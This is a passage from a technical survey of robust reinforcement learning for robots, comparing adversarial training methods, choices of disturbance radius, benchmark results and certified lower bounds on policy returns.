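The adaptive force schedule raises the adversary's maximum force much as QARL lowers the temperature. Its poor result suggests that QARL's gain does not come simply from an easy start. In a separate maze test, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg against the wind and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

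In the later comparison by Wu and colleagues, however, QARL scored about the same as RARL. The two comparisons measure different things, but the later one gives little reason to expect QARL to do much better than RARL against a newly trained opponent.

### Preserving part of the reward

A fixed radius treats every state alike, although a small disturbance on a narrow bridge can do more harm than a large one on open ground. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack to the state. An attack is allowed if an agent adapted to it could still achieve

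Q ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

where Q_nominal is the best return without an attack and Q_worst is the best return under the strongest attack in the set. If these are 10 and 2 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 6.8 within reach.

This α works much like the weight on the nominal model in an average. With α = 0.6 and an attack that uses its full allowance, plan A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and plan B is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. The agent prefers B until α exceeds two thirds. The largest radius still matters, because if the set is so wide that both plans can fall to 0, A is worth 6 and B only 4.8, so the agent chooses A over the safer plan.

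With neural networks, a critic learns to predict the return for different attack strengths. At each step, the algorithm tests 40 strengths and finds the largest that keeps enough of the reward. It then draws a strength at random, with a 99% chance that it falls below this limit, so the average attack is about a fifth as strong as the limit.

Schott and colleagues tested only attacks on observations. They trained a half-cheetah normally for 20 million steps and then against attacks for another 30 million, with three random starts per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack radius did well at that radius but much less well at others. Agents trained at randomly drawn radii were robust over a broader range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better still over most of the range and gave up less return when there was no attack, though agents trained at a particular radius sometimes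 did slightly better at that radius.

These results appear only as curves, and Schott and colleagues chose the settings using the same kind of test. They also used gradient-based attacks, although a learned adversary is often stronger. The bridge example is most relevant to attacks on the dynamics, which remain future work.

### Comparing the cost with the disturbance

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change the adversary's objective instead. Their method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise

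(total discounted cost to the agent) / (total discounted squared disturbance)

The adversary benefits from a larger disturbance only if the agent's cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. The agent still minimises its ordinary cost. Lee and Lee take the idea from H-infinity control but claim no formal guarantee.

CoDRA is presented as needing no penalty weight, unlike Morimoto and Doya's method, in which the worst-case cost can become infinite if the weight is too small. But the algorithm adds 1 to the estimated cost and to the estimated disturbance before dividing by them, and this constant also affects how hard the adversary pushes. Consider a single step with cost (1 + w)², where w is the disturbance. The exact ratio is (1 + w)²/w², which grows without limit as w approaches 0, so maximizing it would drive the push toward zero. With the added constants, the adversary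 settles at w ≈ 0.62. If an engineer records the same force in units one tenth as large, it settles at a push of only 0.005 in the old units. The experiments also cap the force, so the designer still has to choose a radius.

Lee and Lee trained 20 policies per method to balance one pole or two linked poles on a cart. They then removed the adversary and tested the policies under a constant force or with changed masses. The table shows the average cost in each test, where lower is better, alongside the best result from the six other methods.

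| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two poles, no force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Two poles, force 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Two poles, force 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Two poles, force 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Two poles, light lower and heavy upper pole | 6.17 | 1.65 (PR-MDP) |
| One pole, no force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| One pole, force 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |
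| One pole, worst change of mass | 16.67 | 11.78 (domain randomisation) |

CoDRA clearly helped against moderate forces with two poles, where a fall ends the run. At a force of 4, 8% of its runs ended in a fall, compared with at least 54% for the five main alternatives. With one pole it was never the best method, but it trailed the best by no more than the variation between random starts. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one would do the most damage, but two tasks are too few to confirm this.

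### Choosing a radius

If the real machine already exists, a designer can compare recorded next states with the simulator's predictions. Suppose the error is 0.01 in 95% of the records and 0.1 in the rest. The average squared error, about 0.0006, could be a starting value for ε in WR²L if the records resemble the samples WR²L averages over. WRAAC would need ε = 0.1 to cover every record. Sensor noise adds to the measured error and can make ε too large.

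An average error can also hide important errors. Cao and colleagues point out that a learned simulator may predict common actions well but rare ones badly, because it has seen few examples of them. If the true values of two actions are 10 and 9.9, a 2% error can reverse their order. A designer should therefore check errors separately for rare actions and for states near failure.

A designer can use physical tolerances to set the radius before the machine is built. The designer lists the expected payloads, floor surfaces and motor strengths, runs the simulator at the extremes and measures how far the next state moves, then checks what else that radius permits. For the sliding block, an unweighted radius of 0.039 covers a fall in the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.6, but it also lets the adversary move the block by 0.039 m in a step of 0.01 s, as if the block had an extra speed of 3.9 m/s.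 The position therefore needs a much larger weight in the distance, or the adversary should change only the friction.

The designer can then train policies at several radii and compare their performance in the nominal environment and in environments none of them trained on. The environments used to choose the radius can't also serve as the final test. It also helps to train an ordinary agent in the worst environments the adversary finds. If that agent can't do the task either, the radius may be too large. WRAAC's δ = 3 in Cart-Pole is an extreme case.

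A radius copied from another paper is rarely a good substitute for these checks. The same loss of friction needs a different radius under each of these measures:

| Measure | Radius that just allows the change |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.4 |
| Force on a 1 kg block | 3.9 N |
| Force on a 10 kg block | 39 N |
| W_p, speed in m/s, step of 0.01 s | 0.039 |
| W_p, speed in mm/s, step of 0.01 s | 39 |
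| W_p, speed in m/s, step of 0.005 s | 0.020 |
| Squared W_2, speed in m/s, step of 0.01 s | 0.0015 |
| Total variation | 1 |

(The Wasserstein rows ignore the small change in position.)

Even within one simulator, Reddi and colleagues had to set the maximum force separately for each task, from 0.0005 for a two-link swinging arm to 600 for the four-legged robot in the maze. Settings that replace or supplement a radius can also depend on units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, FARR's λ and QARL's temperatures must be 10 times larger to have the same effect. The α of a reward-preserving attack doesn't need to change because it is a fraction, but the amount of reward it protects still depends on the largest attack in the set.

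## How robustness is tested

A paper that calls a policy robust may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy copes with the disturbances it trained on | New runs with the same kind of disturbance, chosen by an adversary that trained from scratch against the finished policy |
| The policy copes with stronger or different disturbances | Tests with disturbances that nobody used for training or for choosing settings |
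| The policy's return cannot fall below a stated bound | A proof that covers every disturbance in a defined set, for the policy exactly as it will run |

Testing a policy against attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return. If the return falls from 10 without disturbance to 6 under the strongest attack tried so far, the worst-case return is at most 6, but an untried attack might reduce it to 1. A proof gives a lower bound. If it guarantees a return of at least 3, the worst-case return is between 3 and 6.

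### Attacks that are too weak

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an adversary that exposed a flaw older attacks had missed in their half-cheetah agent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes another case, in which newly trained opponents beat strong agents in simulated two-player robot games by confusing them rather than by playing well. One defence failed when the researchers trained new opponents against the defended agents. A robot working alone has no such opponent, but a tester should still retrain the attacker after every change to the agent.

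Attacks that follow the critic's gradient may also be weak because the gradient can point to states where the critic is wrong rather than to states that are bad for the agent. Stanton and colleagues suspect this explains their results from training agents against two kinds of adversary that shift the next state. One moved the state in the direction in which the critic's estimate fell fastest, and the other learned a linear rule. Agents trained against the linear adversary were more robust. WRAAC also uses the critic's gradient to find its shifted states, so it may have the same weakness.

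When only a few simulator parameters vary, testers can evaluate a policy without an attacker. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) runs each trained policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and reports the lowest return. A full grid over the 21 parameters in the WR²L tests would have too many points to run, and a coarse grid can miss a narrow range in which the policy fails.

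### Tests that resemble the training

An agent that scores well against the disturbances it trained on may not cope with others. Stanton and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that shifted the next state by at most about 0.007, then tested them with changes in mass and friction that none had met in training. They compared adversarial training with plain training and random noise, spending the same effort on tuning each and using ten random starts. Adversarial training helped on the hopper, the walker and the ant, but not on the half-cheetah or a humanoid.

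An agent made robust to one kind of disturbance may become less robust to another. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed minimal harmful changes to the screen for ordinary and adversarially trained Atari agents. The changes for adversarially trained agents lay more at low frequencies, meaning they were broad and gradual rather than fine speckle. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports that adversarially trained agents were less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes that are also hard to see. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

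These results are good evidence that limiting attacks to small changes in each pixel leaves out changes that matter. They are weaker evidence against adversarial training in general, because the agents played from images and trained against tiny pixel changes. Stanton and colleagues' agents observed the robot's state directly, and adversarial training made them more robust to natural changes on three of five tasks. A designer can check whether it does the same for a particular robot by testing ordinary changes, such as different lighting or a worn sensor, alongside attacks.

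### Seeds, averages and baselines

Training twice with the same method can produce very different policies. If the scores of separately trained agents have a standard deviation of 1,000, then with five agents per method, two averages must differ by about 1,460 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 agents per method, a difference of 640 is enough. Testing each agent more often helps little, because it only measures the same few agents more precisely.

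An average over test conditions can hide failures in some of them. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a method without robust training kept a good average return when an adversary altered its actions, but its worst-case return dropped sharply. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) reports both the average and the lowest return over a grid of simulators, with each figure based on ten training runs.

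The baseline also matters, because a new method that has only been shown to beat an ordinary agent, as WRAAC was, might do no better than domain randomisation or plain noise.

### RoAd-RL: attacks and filters

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a shared library for testing agents under altered observations. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic on a moon-landing game and a motorway driving game. They then altered the observations with three attacks that use the agents' gradients. FGSM takes one gradient step, PGD takes ten smaller ones, and JSMA changes only the most influential values. The defences filter each observation before it reaches the agent. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work, and the benchmark does not include WR²L, WRAAC or any other Wasserstein method.

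The score is the area under the curve of return against attack radius, for radii from 0 to 0.05, divided by the same agent's area without an attack or filter. A score of 1 means no loss of return.

| Task, agent and attack | No filter | Moving average | Rounding to 4 bits | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
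| Landing, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| Landing, Soft Actor-Critic, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Landing, PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Driving, Soft Actor-Critic, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |
| Driving, PPO, any attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the landing game, outlier clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. Mohan and colleagues recommend the moving average, which recovered much of the score that the Soft Actor-Critic agent had lost in that game. But in the driving game, the moving average nearly halved the score of an agent that the attack had not harmed.

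Several of these scores are misleading on their own. The PPO lander scores above 1 because it had learned so little that small disturbances sometimes helped. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, and the lander's performance collapsed at larger radii while its overall score stayed above 1. An undisturbed return near zero also makes the ratio extreme, so a fall from 10 to −164 gives −16.4. An agent that took the same action whatever it observed, like the cart that ignores its sensor, would produce the same perfect row as the PPO driver.

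The area can also be high when an agent fails completely at one of the tested radii. If straight lines connect the results at those radii, an agent that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 still scores 0.75.

The attacks are probably far from the worst possible. One FGSM step hurt the landing DQN agent more than ten PGD steps did, which suggests that neither attack came close to the most harmful change. Both attacks are also computed without accounting for the filter, so an attack designed for the filtered agent might do more damage. Each score averages 600 test runs, but all the runs use the same trained agent.

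### RobustRLlib: 17 robust methods

RobustRLlib had two main forerunners. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provided six MuJoCo tasks with two types of uncertainty set, and *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers changes to observations, actions, dynamics and rewards. According to *RobustRLlib*, each of these benchmarks evaluated four robust methods. RobustRLlib includes 17 robust methods and 273 test disturbances, and most of its tests use five trained agents per method.

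The main comparison covers 14 robust and six ordinary methods on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Scores run from about 0 for a random or failing policy to about 100 for a strong reference. On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. For the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%.

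Part of that lead comes from better underlying algorithms, and the next table separates that part from the rest. "Offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data, while "online" methods keep running the simulator.

| Robust methods | Gain over the same algorithm without the robust part (95% interval) | Gain over all ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or observations | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
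| Online, changed simulator or outside forces | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generated future states | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The methods that generate future states have the largest lead over ordinary methods, but their gain over their base algorithm is small and uncertain. The online gains also need some caution, because ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million. On the walking robots, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% in training, and the main test changed the same three properties.

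In a separate test on the hopper, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while ATLA with an LSTM and the SA penalty did best under altered observations and altered actions. The results for delays and altered actions are more informative, because neither method's training included those disturbances.

Combined disturbances were much harder. The strongest online and offline methods both scored less than half as much as they did undisturbed when friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delays all changed together. Delays of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) alone reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds.

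A policy can also score well on its task while behaving unsafely. SPiDR and domain randomisation both opened a drawer with a simulated robot arm in 99.6% of test runs. SPiDR, which penalises uncertain safety outcomes, kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of its runs, while domain randomisation never did.

The size of a disturbance can be a poor guide to its harm. In a test of a model that controls two robot arms from camera images, blurring changed the images by 13% and cut performance to a third, while a brightness change about seven times as large barely reduced it. The test measured performance by how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not by how often they completed the task.

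RobustRLlib does not include WR²L, WRAAC or any other method with a Wasserstein constraint. The closest is RFQI, an offline method that constrains the total variation distance. Therefore, neither RobustRLlib nor RoAd-RL shows how Wasserstein methods compare with the alternatives.

### A certified lower bound

Certification replaces the search for a damaging attack with a proof. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies policies whose observations an adversary can alter. The policy must be smoothed, meaning it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. The proof depends on this noise, so the policy must keep adding it in deployment.

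The adversary shifts the observations by δ₁, …, δ_T and has one budget for the whole run:

(‖δ₁‖^p + … + ‖δ_T‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε

In an SA-MDP, the adversary can use the full radius at every step. If the adversary instead has one budget for all steps, with p = 2 and ε = 0.5, spreading it evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05 per step.

Li and colleagues bound a risk-sensitive score instead of the average return:

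U = (1/β) log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β < 0

This score is lower for policies whose returns vary more. If a policy's return is 10 or 2 with equal probability, the average return is 6, but U is about 3.35 for β = −0.5. As β approaches 0, U approaches the average.

The noise limits what the adversary can achieve because the noisy versions of a true and a shifted observation overlap. Suppose the adversary shifts only the first observation, by at most ε. Everything after that observation follows the same rules as before, so the total variation distance between the disturbed and undisturbed distributions of whole runs is at most

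ρ = 2Φ( ε / (2σ) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The certificate is the lowest U over all distributions of runs within this distance. Many of them could not result from any real shift, so the bound is valid but often loose.

For example, suppose a policy with σ = 0.2 succeeds in 95% of undisturbed runs. For ε = 0.1, ρ is about 0.20, so the certified success rate is 75%. For p = 2, Li and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence instead, which can raise this figure to about 87%.

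As in WRAAC, duality turns the search over distributions into a calculation with undisturbed samples. Write X = exp(β · return). Since β is negative, the lowest U corresponds to the highest average of X, which is

min over λ > 0 and c of λ( ρ − c + E[ φ*(c + X/λ) ] )

For total variation, φ*(y) is the larger of y and −½ when y is at most ½, and infinite otherwise. The calculation has three steps:

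1. Run the smoothed policy a modest number of times and use the results to choose λ and c.
2. Run it M more times and average φ*(c + X/λ) with λ and c fixed.
3. Add K √( ln 200 / (2M) ) to that average to allow for sampling error, where K is the range of φ*, then convert the result into a bound on U.

The bound holds with 99% confidence, and the correction is about 0.016 when K = 1 and M = 10,000. The published listing takes the exponential after every step, but a reimplementation should add up the rewards of a run before taking it.

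The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues cite *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which proves that the worst case for a smoothed policy is an adversary that uses its whole budget on the first observation. This supports the assumption for p = 2, and also for p = 1, because any shifts within a p = 1 budget are also within the p = 2 budget. For p above 2, the same ε allows a larger total shift when the adversary spreads it over many steps, so the assumption needs a separate argument.

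The allowed distance ρ grows quickly with the budget. For the noise levels in the experiments, it is:

| Budget ε | Moon landing, σ = 0.05 | Cart-Pole, σ = 0.2 | Machine repair, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of risk aversion on these three tasks. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially for large budgets, but the most risk-averse training lowered it again. In the repair task, a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but repairing too early wastes money. Where ρ is close to 1, the set includes distributions made up almost entirely of the worst runs, so the higher bounds there probably reflect less severe bad runs rather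 than better resistance to attacks.

Li and colleagues publish the bounds as curves, without the return under any attack, so their results do not show how far the bound lies below measured performance. *CROP* (2021) plots both the bound and the return under attack for its own certificates. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* also reports attacks on smoothed agents, but the remaining gap could have come from a loose bound or a weak attack. In Pong and Cart-Pole, however, ordinary agents under attack scored below the certified bound for smoothed ones, so the guarantee was strong enough to be useful. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), whose framework Li and colleagues extend, reports tighter bounds than earlier methods and also covers altered actions.

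The new certificate covers only altered observations. It assumes that the deployed robot has the same dynamics as the simulator that produced the runs, so its guarantee does not apply if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

### Tests on physical machines

Measurements from real robots can show whether simulated disturbances are realistic in size. For the two-armed robot, *RobustRLlib* obtained a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians from hardware logs, both at the second of its four disturbance levels. The benchmark did not run its policies on the robot, and the RoAd-RL tests were also simulated.

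Running the policy on the physical machine can reveal problems that the simulator leaves out. For example, the bicycle fell when controlled by the policy trained without randomisation, and attacks within that simulator's settings might not have found this failure.

Physical tests are usually too few to establish a low failure rate. The quadruped that Naik and colleagues trained with varied friction did not fall in ten forward walks on wet vinyl. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent trials without a fall, all on the same kind of floor.
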